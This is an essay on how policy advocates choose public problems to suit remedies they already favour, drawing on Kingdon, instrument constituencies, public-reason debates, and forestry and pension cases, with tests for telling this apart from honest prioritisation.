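# How policy advocates choose problems to fit their remedies, with cases from AI governance

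## How policy studies explains remedies that come before problems

Some policy advocates start from a harm and look for a measure that might reduce it, while others start with a measure and look for a public problem that will help get it passed into law. Political scientists have written about this second approach since the 1970s, and one of their best-known examples comes from American transport.

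In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described how supporters of urban mass transit changed their argument for federal money as national concerns changed. They first said transit would reduce traffic by getting commuters out of their cars. When attention moved from congestion to the environment, they said it would reduce air pollution, and when attention moved to energy shortages, they said it would save fuel. The remedy (the policy an advocate wants a government to adopt) stayed much the same while the stated problem (the harm the advocate publicly gives as the reason for the remedy) changed twice.

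Kingdon's three episodes simplify a longer debate. *What's the Purpose of Mass Transit?* (Eno Center for Transportation, 2018) describes a dispute over whether transit was more about transport or more about urban development and land use. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had federal responsibility for transit until 1968, when the Department of Transportation took over. Transit's supporters need not have been acting in bad faith. A full train takes cars off the road, which cuts some exhaust and fuel use, so all three claims could be true. Kingdon was interested in the order of events. Supporters backed transit before they took up pollution or fuel, and they continued to back it after each new argument had lost its novelty.

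### The textbook order and the garbage can

Students of public policy usually learn that a government notices a problem, analysts draw up possible solutions, and decision-makers choose the best one. Béland and Howlett, in *How Solutions Chase Problems*, trace this order to Harold Lasswell and other founders of policy studies in the 1950s, and regard it as still the orthodox view. Early critics such as Herbert Simon and Charles Lindblom mostly doubted that officials could find the best solution, and said less about whether the problem comes first. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, treats the full "policy cycle", in which implementation and evaluation follow the choice and lead to a new one, as fiction, useful mainly as a contrast with what governments do.

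In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who studied how organisations make decisions, directly challenged the sequence from problem to solution. In their garbage can model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a decision move through an organisation more or less independently. A meeting is like a bin into which members throw the problems and solutions they bring with them, and the decision depends on what is in the bin at the time. Some of what they throw in are "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". One example is the computer, a product whose promoters look for uses for it without waiting for the payroll office to report a problem.

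Phrases such as "solutions looking for problems" are shorthand for people looking for problems that fit the solutions they favour. Much of the later research has tried to identify these people.

### Three streams and a window

Kingdon extended the idea from single organisations to the US federal government. His multiple streams framework has three streams instead of four ingredients. Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, that Kingdon combined participants and occasions for decision into one stream, which he called politics, and kept problems and policies as separate streams.

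The problem stream begins with conditions, or facts about the world. A condition becomes a problem when people come to think that government should do something about it. *The Multiple Streams Framework and the Problem Broker* (Knaggård 2015) lists the prompts that Kingdon thought most important: a change in an indicator, such as average commuting time; a focusing event, such as an accident or an attack, which can draw sudden attention; and feedback from an existing programme. People also turn conditions into problems by comparing them with an ideal, by comparing their own country with others, or by moving a subject from one category to another. Kingdon illustrated recategorisation with disabled people's difficulty in using buses and subways. Subsidised taxis might solve this if it is a transport problem, but if it is a civil rights problem, disabled people are entitled to the same buses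 and subways as everybody else, and the remedy is lifts and ramps.

In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work on proposals. Kingdon compared this process to a primeval soup in which ideas float about, combine and mostly die. Those that survive are technically workable, affordable and acceptable to enough of the specialists. A proposal for major change can take years or decades to "soften", as Kingdon put it, while people who might object revise it and get used to it.

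The politics stream consists of the national mood, election results, changes of administration and pressure from interest groups. It can change quickly and independently of the other two streams.

Policy windows, short periods in which a government is ready to act on a subject, open only occasionally. For the government to act, somebody must join a problem to a solution while politicians are receptive, which Kingdon called coupling. Because the window is short and proposals mature slowly, the proposal has to exist before the window opens. Cairney compares the situation to a space launch, in which controllers abandon the mission unless the weather, the machinery and everything else are right at the same time.

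In the transit example, the sequence is roughly as follows. Supporters keep a funding proposal alive for years among transport specialists. Then something outside their control makes air pollution a national concern, and an administration that wants to be seen acting on pollution takes office. The supporters present transit as a pollution measure, and the proposal reaches the agenda if Congress and the administration agree. If they do not, according to Knaggård, the supporters may offer the same package later, take it to another institution, or attach the policy to a different problem.

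Most of this effort fails. Public attention can turn to a problem and away again without any major change in policy. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) uses the streams metaphor to explain the gap between attention to a problem and the adoption of a meaningful solution. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that focusing events do not open policy windows automatically, and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use them. Some windows are quite predictable. In a quantitative study of Canadian politics, Michael Howlett found that elections were the most frequent source, which gives advocates a date to prepare for.

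In 2015, Nicole Herweg and colleagues split the process into two couplings, one that puts a proposal on the agenda and a later one that gets it adopted. Vetoes, party numbers and bargaining matter more in the second, so a problem that helped a proposal win attention may be of little use when legislators negotiate the text.

Cairney admires the framework but says that most scholars apply it superficially. A review he cites found 311 applications published between 2000 and 2014, but he complains that it is hard to accumulate knowledge from work that borrows a metaphor without connecting it to results. The streams are also less separate in some settings than in others. In Texas school policy, Scott Robinson and Warren Eller found the same key people active in all three. The framework helps describe the order in which things happened, but it is much weaker at predicting which proposal will win.

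Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, object more pointedly to the claim that a finished solution must be waiting. They argue that Kingdon had in mind situations with too much information and too many ways of reading it, whereas sometimes almost nothing is known. They imagine a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises and nobody can yet say why, for how long, or which districts it threatens. No worked-out policy exists, but the city may well act anyway, and they expect it to fall back on rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle (protect first, before the evidence is complete). Their argument is theoretical and offers hypotheses, so it does not yet overturn Kingdon's account. If it is right, advocates with a prepared remedy have less of a monopoly in new and poorly understood fields than that account implies.

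### Which way the coupling runs

Nikolaos Zahariadis named two directions of coupling in 2003, and Hemesath and Wenzelburger restate them. In consequential coupling, policymakers already see a situation as a problem, and an advocate attaches a worked-out solution to it. In doctrinal coupling, the solution comes first. An advocate uses a political opening, such as the arrival of a new government, to sell a favourite proposal, and then needs a problem to justify it.

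Doctrinal coupling is a poor match for problem shopping, because the terms "doctrinal" and "consequential" describe what opened a policy window, not what the advocate wanted or for how long. When the transit supporters took up pollution, it was already a prominent problem and they attached a ready solution to it, so the coupling looks consequential. But over fifteen years the same people carried one solution from problem to problem, a pattern that an analyst who studies a single window could easily miss.

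A remedy that existed before its problem became prominent is therefore only weak evidence that advocates chose the problem to fit the remedy. In Kingdon's account, nearly every successful remedy predates the policy window in which it is adopted, including remedies designed for exactly that problem. An engineer who has spent ten years on flood barriers will have a proposal ready the day after a flood. Cairney goes further and recommends preparing early, because people who wait for attention before they start work will be too late.

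### The people who do the joining

Kingdon's central figure is the policy entrepreneur, a person who invests time, reputation and other resources in a proposal. Policy entrepreneurs may be legislators, officials, lobbyists or academics. Kingdon writes that they "lie in wait in and around government" for a problem or a political change to which they can couple their proposal.

Knaggård objects that this account gives the entrepreneur too large a role. If the entrepreneur defines the problem while attaching a policy to it, problems and policies are no longer separate streams. She therefore adds the problem broker, who frames a condition as a public problem and persuades policymakers to accept that frame. A broker argues that something must be done, while an entrepreneur argues for a specific policy. In her research on climate policy, Knaggård found actors, mostly scientists, who argued that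 climate change was a public problem but deliberately declined to recommend policies. Their descriptions of the problem still helped some entrepreneurs and hindered others.

One person can be both broker and entrepreneur, so researchers have to check whether a broker stays silent about policy rather than assume it from a job title. Knaggård also notes that entrepreneurs can choose among definitions of a problem only if their preferred policy fits several. If it fits only one, they have to adjust. Mass transit fit several definitions, while a vaccine against a single disease would fit only one.

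Other scholars look at groups. Jan-Peter Voss and Arno Simons, studying the rise of emissions trading in Europe, noticed a network of academics, consultants, officials and businesses held together by the policy instrument rather than by shared politics or a shared view of the problem. They called such a network an instrument constituency. Its members develop the instrument, supply the expertise and services it needs, and spread stories that make it attractive. In doing so, they come to depend on its survival. Careers, research fields and consulting firms can grow up around it.

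Béland and Howlett place instrument constituencies alongside two kinds of group that political scientists already recognized, and assign each of the three to one of Kingdon's streams.

| Group | Stream | Common bond | Typical members | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Problems | Shared knowledge | Scientists and other experts | Working out what the problem is |
| Instrument constituency | Policies | Commitment to a tool | Consultants, administrators, technicians | Developing and promoting the tool |
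| Advocacy coalition | Politics | Shared beliefs and political interests | Politicians, parties, legislators | Matching goals to tools and fighting for adoption |

Kingdon left open the question of who keeps promoting a solution while no problem is available for it. The answer is an instrument constituency, a group of people who support a particular policy tool. *Instrument constituencies and public policy-making* (Béland, Howlett and Mukherjee, 2017) gives the example of climate policy, where the experts who define the problem form one group and the supporters of tradable pollution permits form another, though some people belong to both.

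The table draws cleaner distinctions than the evidence supports. When Béland and Howlett wrote, the concept rested largely on two studies of environmental trading schemes. They offered their own cases, on social insurance and pensions, as illustrations and made no strict causal claims. The first row is also disputed. Knaggård reads epistemic communities as groups that share beliefs about both a problem and its solution, which would put them in two streams. The definition that Béland and Howlett take from Peter Haas gives her some support, because it includes a common policy enterprise to which the experts apply their competence. Experts who only diagnose problems may therefore be rarer than the table suggests.

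Large technology companies do not fit any of these categories well. Signé summarises work by Khanal and colleagues (2025), who describe these companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" active in all three streams: they draw attention to some issues ahead of others, offer their own platforms as the answer to policy problems, and pay for lobbying and research. A company active in all three streams has less need to wait for a policy window.

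### Causal stories

The choice of problem matters because a description of a harm usually includes its cause, and the cause suggests a remedy. Deborah Stone made this argument in a 1989 article on causal stories, the accounts political actors give of how a bad condition came about. People regard a condition as a misfortune while they attribute it to nature or fate, and it becomes a political problem when they come to attribute it to human action.

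Stone sorted the stories by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether that person intended the result. Suppose the fish in a river die. If a drought warmed the water, the cause is accidental, and government can do little beyond relief. If a factory owner poured out poison knowing it would kill them, the cause is intentional, and punishment or a ban seems natural. If farmers spread fertiliser without knowing that rain would wash it into the river, the cause is inadvertent, which suggests advice, warnings or a standard. If the harm comes through an intermediary carrying out somebody else's design, such as a valve that opens on schedule because an engineer set it to, the cause is mechanical, and people then debate the role of whoever designed the system.

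Each story identifies somebody who must stop, pay or change. Stone added that a story also gives authority to whoever can claim to be able to fix the problem, such as an inspectorate, a profession or a court. An advocate who already wants an inspectorate therefore has a reason to prefer the story about the factory.

Advocates' preference for a remedy does not determine whether their account of the problem is true. Cairney describes how tobacco control campaigners combined the scientific evidence with appeals about harm to children, estimates of economic cost and descriptions of smoking as an epidemic. They chose these frames for effect, but smoking was as dangerous as they said.

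### Problem surfing, problem shopping and venue shopping

The closest thing to an established term for this practice is *problem surfing*. Jessica Boscarino introduced it in a 2009 study of forest advocacy groups to describe the search for prominent issues to attach to a solution that advocates already favour. *Problem shopping* is an informal label that appears to have no standard definition in policy studies. It means choosing which problem to stress because it suits a remedy already preferred. The two terms overlap heavily, but problem surfing emphasises salience, which is how much attention the public and politicians are giving a problem. Problem shopping also covers choosing an obscure problem that suits the remedy better.

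Advocates have reason to seek salience because politicians respond to some versions of an issue more than others. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media tended to come before attention in Congress for the economic side of the subject, but not for its ethical side. An advocate whose remedy could serve either purpose would have an obvious reason to talk about the economy, but so would one who sincerely believed that the economic harm was larger. Distinguishing problem shopping from honest prioritisation therefore takes evidence about things like order, persistence and fit, as well as a plausible motive.

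Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used the similar-sounding term *venue shopping* for a different practice, choosing where to press a case. Advocates who make no progress in a national legislature may turn to a court, a state government or an international body with a more sympathetic audience. They can do this without changing how they describe the problem.

Describing a problem differently sometimes moves the decision to a new venue. Cairney's example is the ban on smoking in public places in Scotland, which was a matter for the Westminster Parliament when framed as health and safety but for the Scottish Parliament once reframed as public health. Cairney at first thought this might be one of many such shifts, but he saw no other in the following ten years and now warns against overstating how often advocates can achieve one.

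## How to tell problem shopping from honest prioritisation

An advocate who chooses a problem with a remedy already in mind may be doing what a sensible policy analyst would do. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who helped to found the study of public policy, argued in the 1970s that analysts cannot properly describe a problem until they have some idea of what to do about it (*Policy Analysis Is What Information Systems Are Not*, reissued 2018). A problem in policy analysis, he wrote, "cannot exist apart from a proposed solution". He called his wish to go to Mars a longing rather than a problem, because he had no means of getting there. He could not explain how the tides affect the stock market either, and that would become a problem only once he had a hypothesis about something he could influence.

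When a town's streets flood, the council can clear the drains but can't stop the rain, so on Wildavsky's view the council's policy problem is the blocked drains, not the rain. A councillor who talks about drains because she knows how to clear them has chosen her problem to suit a remedy, but few people would object.

Wildavsky did not think just any solution would do. In his introduction to the reissue of Wildavsky's *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis*, the political scientist B. Guy Peters describes a policy world full of enthusiasts, each convinced of having the one solution to some issue. He says the analyst's task is to make them think about costs and unintended effects. Wildavsky's definition therefore allows people to set aside problems that nobody can do anything about, but it gives them no reason to consider only one remedy.

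Effective altruists, who try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, include remedies in their rankings more formally. They compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and in the stricter version of the method these are three quantities to multiply together:

- Importance is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in the resources devoted to it.
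- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra pound increases those resources.

Problems can be compared by how much good an extra pound would do. Suppose one problem causes ten times as much harm as another but already receives a hundred times as much money, and the two are equally tractable. An extra pound then does ten times as much good on the smaller problem. Somebody who campaigns on the smaller problem therefore has a good reason to pass over the larger one, and this choice alone is not evidence of problem shopping.

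Tractability is the weak point in a ranking of problems, because it depends on the remedy. If an advocate considers only her own remedy when estimating tractability, every problem that suits it will look tractable and the others will look hopeless. The ranking is informative only if she judges each problem by the best remedy she can find for it.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reason

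People can also support the same measure for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *incompletely theorised agreement* for cases in which people settle a practical question without resolving their deeper disagreement. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed such agreements for AI policy, where some researchers worry mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others about more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas thought these agreements suitable when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical issue is urgent.

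One example from Stix and Maas is a set of norms about publishing AI research that others might misuse. Some supporters would be thinking of fraud and the abuse of vulnerable people, and others of the long-term risks of developing advanced AI in the open. Stix and Maas also describe the technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. They continued to agree closely on concrete policy goals, and their work helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty.

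In an agreement of this kind, people support one measure for different reasons, and each person may have held the same reason all along. In problem shopping, as in Kingdon's transit case, the same supporters move from one reason to the next. The two can look very similar from outside because both link one measure to several stated problems.

Stix and Maas acknowledge three risks. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. By settling early on policy X, the parties may cut short a conversation that would have led them all to prefer policy Y. They may also agree only on something as vague as "responsible" development, which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore advise staying close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

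### When one remedy is best for everything

Listeners should be wary of a pattern that Gregory Lewis, a writer on effective altruism, named "surprising and suspicious convergence". In his example, Oliver argues that giving money to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver tells her that giving to the opera is best for human welfare too.

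Lewis's objection is mostly statistical. An option that does well by one standard tends to do fairly well by another, but it is seldom the best by both. Fit people tend to run fast and throw far, but the fastest runner is unlikely to be the best thrower. One reason is specialisation, since training for one event takes time from the other. The other is chance, since many people run nearly as fast and one of them probably throws farther. In the extreme case, where ten remedies score at random on each of three problems, the best remedy for the first has one chance in a hundred of also being the best for the other two.

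The objection does not apply to the weaker claim that a remedy helps with several problems. A new railway, for example, may reduce congestion, exhaust fumes and fuel use. It would be much more surprising if the railway were the best available measure against all three, because someone who cared only about exhaust fumes would also consider engine standards and might well find them cheaper.

It is sometimes unsurprising that different problems lead to the same remedy. The problems may share a cause, as when burning coal produces both smog and carbon dioxide, or there may be only a few options. A broadly described remedy, such as "more regulation", can keep coming first because it covers thousands of measures. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a post that its author describes as "vague musings", compares the best actions for people who give great moral weight to the far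 future and for people who do not. It offers many weak arguments that a match would be neither surprising nor suspicious, but leaves open whether the actions do match.

Lewis's test applies to his own side too. In a discussion of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky had created the site partly to persuade people that research on safe AI was the best use of money, and that much of the reasoning there led to this conclusion wherever it started. The commenter did not necessarily disagree with the conclusion, and a reply added that a conclusion can be suspicious without being wrong.

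### Offering reasons one does not hold

Suppose a man wants a 20 mph speed limit in his town because he likes quiet streets. He finds that his neighbours care more about injured children, so he talks about them instead. Theorists of public reason, who hold that rules must be justifiable to everyone who has to live under them, disagree about whether he may do this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* sets out the stricter position, which comes from John Rawls. On constitutional questions and basic justice, citizens owe one another an explanation of how shared political values support what they advocate and vote for. Rawls considered this a moral duty, not a legal one, and held judges, officials and candidates to it more strictly. The profile *Micah J. Schwartzman* describes the legal philosopher as similarly defending sincerity, candour and truthfulness as crucial to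 the integrity of political and legal processes.

Gerald Gaus argued that when we make moral demands of other people, they must have sufficient reason to comply. Because different people have different reasons, a demand must rest on reasons they have, not just on the truth as we see it. He and Kevin Vallier concluded that a law may be legitimate even if no single reason for it persuades everybody. Philosophers call this view "convergence" too, but it concerns many reasons for one law, whereas Lewis was writing about one option that wins by many standards. *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* adds that a rule admitting only shared reasons discriminates against a number of social groups, including many religious communities.

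Jonathan Quong objects that this view makes people insincere. If Alf supports a law for one reason and Betty for another, and Alf thinks Betty's reason is false, then Alf must think Betty has no good reason to support the law. He manipulates her by going along with her support.

Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, replies with the case of Charles, who refuses pork because he accepts the authority of the Torah. Deborah rejects that authority, but she can see that Charles reasons well from his own beliefs and so has a reason to refuse. Billingham keeps a sincerity requirement. One person, Alf, may support a law only if he believes he is justified in endorsing it and does not believe it is impossible to justify to another person, Betty. If Betty supports the law because of information that Alf knows to be false, he may not take advantage of her mistake.

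By this standard, the man who likes quiet streets has done nothing wrong if he believes the limit would protect children. He would be manipulating his neighbours if he knew the injury figures were wrong. Much problem surfing would therefore count as sincere, since its claims may well be true.

Sincerity also requires less than full openness. Schwartzman argues in *Judicial Sincerity* that judges who give sincere justifications for their decisions meet the demands of legitimate adjudication, even though a general duty of candour would require more of them and candour may be desirable.

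*Motive Matters* presents the harder case of a person who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people, and who would oppose it less or not at all without that dislike. Reasonable people disagree about the policy, and he could borrow their arguments. The paper argues that even if he has good reasons to offer, they are not why he disagrees, as they are for reasonable people. This seems right as a judgement of him, but his motive doesn't change how strong the borrowed arguments are.

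*Public Reason's Chaos Theorem* offers a proof that better institutions cannot always remove the temptation, because no design for democratic deliberation can guarantee that citizens will always have an incentive to argue only for what they believe is just. A strong norm of sincerity also has drawbacks. *The trouble with being earnest* (2006) raises the worry that people who prize straight talk may undervalue other ways of communicating, which affects whose voices they treat as legitimate.

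### The six tests

If sincerity permits so much and outsiders can't read an advocate's mind, they have to judge by conduct. Six tests cover most of the relevant conduct.

| Test | Question | Answer that suggests problem shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Which did the advocate adopt first, the remedy or the stated problem? | The remedy |
| Persistence | What happens to the remedy when the stated problem fades? | The advocate keeps it and finds another problem |
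| Fit | Would the remedy reduce the stated problem? | Barely, or only by an unlikely route |
| Rival remedies | Did the advocate weigh other ways of reducing the same problem? | No, or only ones that were bound to lose |
| Contrary evidence | Does the advocate report findings that weaken the case? | No |
| Disclosure | Does the advocate publicly state the main reason for wanting the remedy? | No, the main reason appears only in private or to other audiences |

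The best evidence of whether an advocate started with the problem or the remedy is dated documents, such as old speeches, draft bills, founding statements and grant applications. The order matters because someone who looks for the best way to prevent injuries to children and ends up with a 20 mph limit has compared it, at least roughly, with other measures, while someone who already wanted the limit and then noticed the injuries has not. But in Kingdon's framework most successful remedies are older than the political openings that get them adopted, so honest advocates will often fail this test. Publications are also easier to date than worries, since a doctor may have been troubled by road injuries for twenty years before writing about them.

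Evidence on *persistence* comes from what an advocate does after conditions change. If injuries to children fall sharply because the town has built a new bypass, a group that cared mainly about injuries might turn to something else or ask for less. If it instead makes the same demand, citing noise and then air quality, its members are probably united by the remedy. The test can mislead when the remedy really serves several ends, or when dropping it would let the problem return, as with vaccination against a disease that has become rare. Persistence is also to an advocate's credit when public attention has faded but the harm has not shrunk. Less obviously, the test can miss problem shopping. Peters (2005), in *The Problem of Policy Problems*, notes that an issue is difficult to reframe once people have defined it in political terms. An advocate who has privately moved on to another problem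 may therefore keep citing the old one because everyone expects it.

*Fit* is mostly a question of cause and effect. Trials and comparisons with other places are the best evidence, and the text of a proposal can show whether it reaches the source of the harm. Judging fit also requires a precisely stated problem. Peters warns that labels such as "environmental" conceal a good deal of variety. In the United States, federal rules directly regulate water pollution from an identifiable point, such as a pipe, but generally do not regulate runoff that way. A permit for pipes therefore fits only part of the problem called "water pollution".

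A poor fit between remedy and problem may be an honest mistake or the first step of a longer plan. In a new field, there may be no trials showing whether the remedy works. A good fit proves little about motive, because a skilled problem shopper looks for a problem that the remedy would reduce. Fit is most useful for judging whether the policy is worth having, which is the more important question for a legislator.

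How an advocate treats *rival remedies* can be more revealing, both in published comparisons and when somebody offers a substitute. If the council proposes raised crossings that would prevent as many injuries as the speed limit at the same cost, a group that cares about injuries should be interested. If the group finds fault with every substitute, it is probably attached to the limit. When Peters and a colleague surveyed people about policy instruments, one group of respondents held that no instrument suits every situation and that the right choice depends on the problem. An advocate who proposes the same remedy for every problem is in effect rejecting that view.

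Comparison with alternatives is an imperfect test because it takes money and expertise, and a small group may reasonably specialise in one measure and leave the comparing to others. It may also have rejected the alternatives years ago for reasons it no longer repeats, or think they have no political chance. A large organisation can publish a long comparison for which it has chosen only weak alternatives.

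To check for *contrary evidence*, a reader can look for citations of disappointing studies, corrections of earlier mistakes, and an account of which figures the advocate examined and left out. Wildavsky thought policy analysis was for organisations that want to correct their mistakes, and that information was good only if they used it to do better, but campaigns often have other purposes. Peters observes in his introduction to Wildavsky's book that people who promise only small improvements fare badly in politics, so even sincere advocates oversell. Some advocates also speak in an assigned role. If the director of a poverty charity is asked to defend her cause on a panel against two rivals, she will present the strongest case she can, and the audience may think she is biased even when she has real doubts. A campaigner can also exploit the test by admitting small weaknesses to look fair about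 large ones.

The *disclosure* test compares what an advocate says in public with what they say elsewhere, in letters to donors, internal memos or interviews given after the campaign. An advocate can fail it without lying, because it requires candour as well as sincerity. It is the hardest of the tests to apply fairly. A coalition may have no single main reason, and one employee's leaked message is not enough to establish one. Payment from an industry shows that an advocate has an interest, but the advocate may have held the same view before being paid. Some people also do not know their own main reason.

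Adding up the failed tests would give a false impression of precision. An advocate who is attached to a remedy will tend to keep it, ignore its rivals and overlook bad news about it, so three failures may all reflect the same attachment. Refusing an equally good substitute is also stronger evidence of problem shopping than failing the test of order, which almost everybody with a finished proposal fails.

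### Illustration: the worst of ten indicators

The test of contrary evidence includes the figures an advocate looked at but did not use. An invented numerical example shows why. Suppose an advocate can choose among ten indicators for a city, such as burglaries, asthma admissions and bus delays. Suppose nothing has really changed, and each indicator moves at random, independently of the others.

Researchers often treat a result as notable if chance alone would produce one at least that bad only 5% of the time. In a city where nothing has happened, each indicator has a 95% chance of staying within this threshold. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The advocate therefore has about a 40% chance of finding at least one indicator that looks alarming.

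The worst indicator also looks fairly bad on average. If the indicators follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the worst of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) worse than the mean. A reader who saw only that figure and assumed the advocate had chosen that indicator beforehand would think that something with about a one in sixteen chance had happened. With twenty indicators, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold rises to 64%, and the worst is on average 1.87 standard deviations worse than the mean.

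Every number the advocate quotes could be accurate, but a reader can correct for the search only if they know that it covered ten indicators. They can then demand a result that chance would produce only 0.5% of the time on any one indicator, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. Real indicators often move together, which makes the search less misleading. If all ten were copies of one series, the chance of a false alarm would be 5% even without the correction.

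An honest person who wants to tackle a city's worst problem will also pick the worst indicator, so that choice alone is not a sign of bad faith. Checking the same indicator a year later helps to distinguish a real problem from a chance result. If the bad figure was purely random, the next one will on average be back at the mean.

### Illustration: what a speaker's word is worth

Most people cannot check the figures, so they have to decide how far to trust the person who quotes them. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that problem X is the city's most serious problem.

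A careful speaker would name X 80% of the time if it were the gravest problem and 5% of the time if it were not. If the listener initially puts the chance that X is the gravest problem at 20%, then X is the gravest problem in 20 of 100 such situations, and she names it in 16 of them. She also names it in 4 of the other 80. She is therefore right in 16 of the 20 situations where she names X, so hearing her name it should raise the listener's estimate to 80%.

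A second speaker has a favourite remedy that suits X. She names X with probability 0.9 if it is the gravest problem and 0.6 if it is not. In the same 100 situations, she names it correctly 18 times and wrongly 48 times. She is right in 18 cases out of 66, so the listener should raise their estimate that X is the gravest problem only from 20% to 27%.

The committed speaker is a little more likely than the careful one to name X when it is the gravest problem, but her claim is weaker evidence because she would so often name X even when it isn't. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between these two probabilities, which is 16 for the careful speaker and 1.5 for the committed one. Nobody knows these numbers for a real advocate, but the six tests give a rough idea of how likely she would have been to name the problem regardless.

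Hearing the committed speaker name X still raises the estimate above 20%. Lowering it because she is biased would be a mistake, since her bias is no evidence that X is minor. If she named some other problem, the estimate would fall to about 6%, because she would do so in only 2 of the 20 cases where X is the gravest problem and in 32 of the other 80. This is why people give special weight to an admission that goes against the speaker's interest.

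Additional supporters are weaker evidence than they may seem. A second committed speaker would raise the estimate from 27% to 36% if she had reached her view independently, but would not raise it if she were only repeating the first.

### What a suspect motive can and cannot show

The calculation concerns testimony, where the listener has only the speaker's word. An argument is different, because other people can examine it. If the man who likes quiet streets produces a sound study of road injuries, the study is as good as it would be if a grieving parent had produced it. Rejecting it because of his motive would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from.

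Motive still matters somewhat when weighing arguments, because advocates choose which ones to present. Lewis gives the example of a person unsure whether God exists who hears the case from a Christian apologist. Each argument may be worth hearing, but the apologist has probably left out the best replies, and the listener should allow for that. Looking for those replies usually does more good than speculating about the apologist.

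Lewis also doubts that Eleanor would gain much by telling Oliver that he is biased. Oliver could answer that her narrow idea of welfare biases her against the opera, and the conversation would get worse. She might also be wrong about him. Opponents of a remedy have their own bias to watch for, which psychologists call solution aversion. People tend to doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed solution.

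Even strong evidence of problem shopping does not prove that an advocate is insincere. Oliver may have loved opera first, looked for reasons afterwards, and come to believe them all. Peters thinks that much overselling in politics comes from genuine commitment. An advocate might fail the tests of order, persistence and rival remedies and still believe she is stating her main reason.

Suspicions of a hidden agenda are common in political life. Chrisman (2022), in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, lists flip-flopping, dog whistles and pandering among the usual complaints about political speech. He values sincerity but argues, partly from philosophical work on self-knowledge, that people who want to repair public debate should also attend to a separate ideal, which he calls discursive integrity. Self-knowledge is difficult, which is a good reason to be modest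 when judging motives. An observer can often establish that a group kept the same remedy through three different problems, or turned down a substitute that would have worked as well, but usually lacks the evidence to tell whether its members knew what they were doing.

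## Two older cases: forest protection and private pensions

In her study of problem surfing, Jessica Boscarino followed two American conservation organisations, the Wilderness Society and the Sierra Club, from 1971 to 1994 as they argued for sustainable forestry. This broadly means cutting timber no faster than a forest can recover. She drew on the groups' member magazines and on interviews. Rozbicka and Spohr (2015), in *Interest groups in multiple streams*, cite her work as empirical evidence that interest groups search current problems for ones to attach to their "pet policies".

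Magazines suit this kind of research because they leave a dated record. Kingdon described mass transit in three episodes, whereas a researcher with 24 years of magazines can check which problem a group stressed in any given year. But a group's magazine is written for its members and may not match what the group tells lawmakers. The Sierra Club (1973) charged members $15 a year, $3 of which paid for the magazine, so most readers presumably cared about wild land already. An editor who wants them to renew has a reason to cover whatever is in the news, even if the club's lobbyists are telling Congress the same thing as last year. Interviews can help, although people remember decisions from twenty years ago imperfectly.

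Rozbicka and Spohr report the finding only in general terms, so it is unclear how closely the two groups tracked public attention, or which problem they stressed when. Attention is also only one possible explanation for a change of argument. After Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, campaigners who could show that logging threatened a protected species had a legal argument against it, even if few people had heard of the animal. Groups also have to join the debate already under way. *Resources and Strategies of Interest Groups*, on forest policy in Oregon, describes how one team's plan got lost in an ongoing political dispute about old-growth forests and endangered species. A group that wanted to be heard in that dispute had good reason to talk about species, whatever it cared about most.

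Sustainable forestry also helps with several problems at once. A standing forest shelters animals, holds soil on slopes and keeps streams cool. The Sierra Club told its readers in 1973 that it worked to restore the quality of the natural environment and maintain the integrity of ecosystems, an aim that covers all of these problems. A club with such a broad purpose can shift its focus from wildlife to water without changing its views.

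### Private pensions, from Chile to Washington

The remedy in the pension case, privatisation, is more specific. Under a traditional public pension, a worker earns a retirement income set by a formula, and the state has to pay it. Under privatisation, the worker and usually the employer pay into a personal savings account, and the pension depends partly on how the investments perform. If the stock market falls just before the worker retires, she bears some of the loss.

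Béland and Howlett use pension privatisation as an example of an instrument constituency, a network held together by support for one policy tool, that operated across many countries. Economists and policy specialists were debating private accounts by the 1970s. Chile's military government, under Augusto Pinochet, carried out the first major privatisation in the early 1980s and completely replaced the country's public pensions.

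Some free-market economists then recommended the Chilean model elsewhere. José Piñera, the US-trained economist who had been Pinochet's minister of labour and social security, lobbied for it in countries as different as Kazakhstan and the United States. Other experts travelled between countries as consultants. The World Bank endorsed private accounts in 1994 and, in later reports, promoted a "multipillar" approach that would make them one part of every national system.

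Supporters linked personal pension accounts to worries about the cost of ageing populations and of traditional public pensions. The number of countries adopting the accounts rose quickly in the mid-1990s, mostly in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Established interests and institutions made privatisation harder in Western Europe and North America, although Sweden included personal accounts in its reform of 1994 to 1998.

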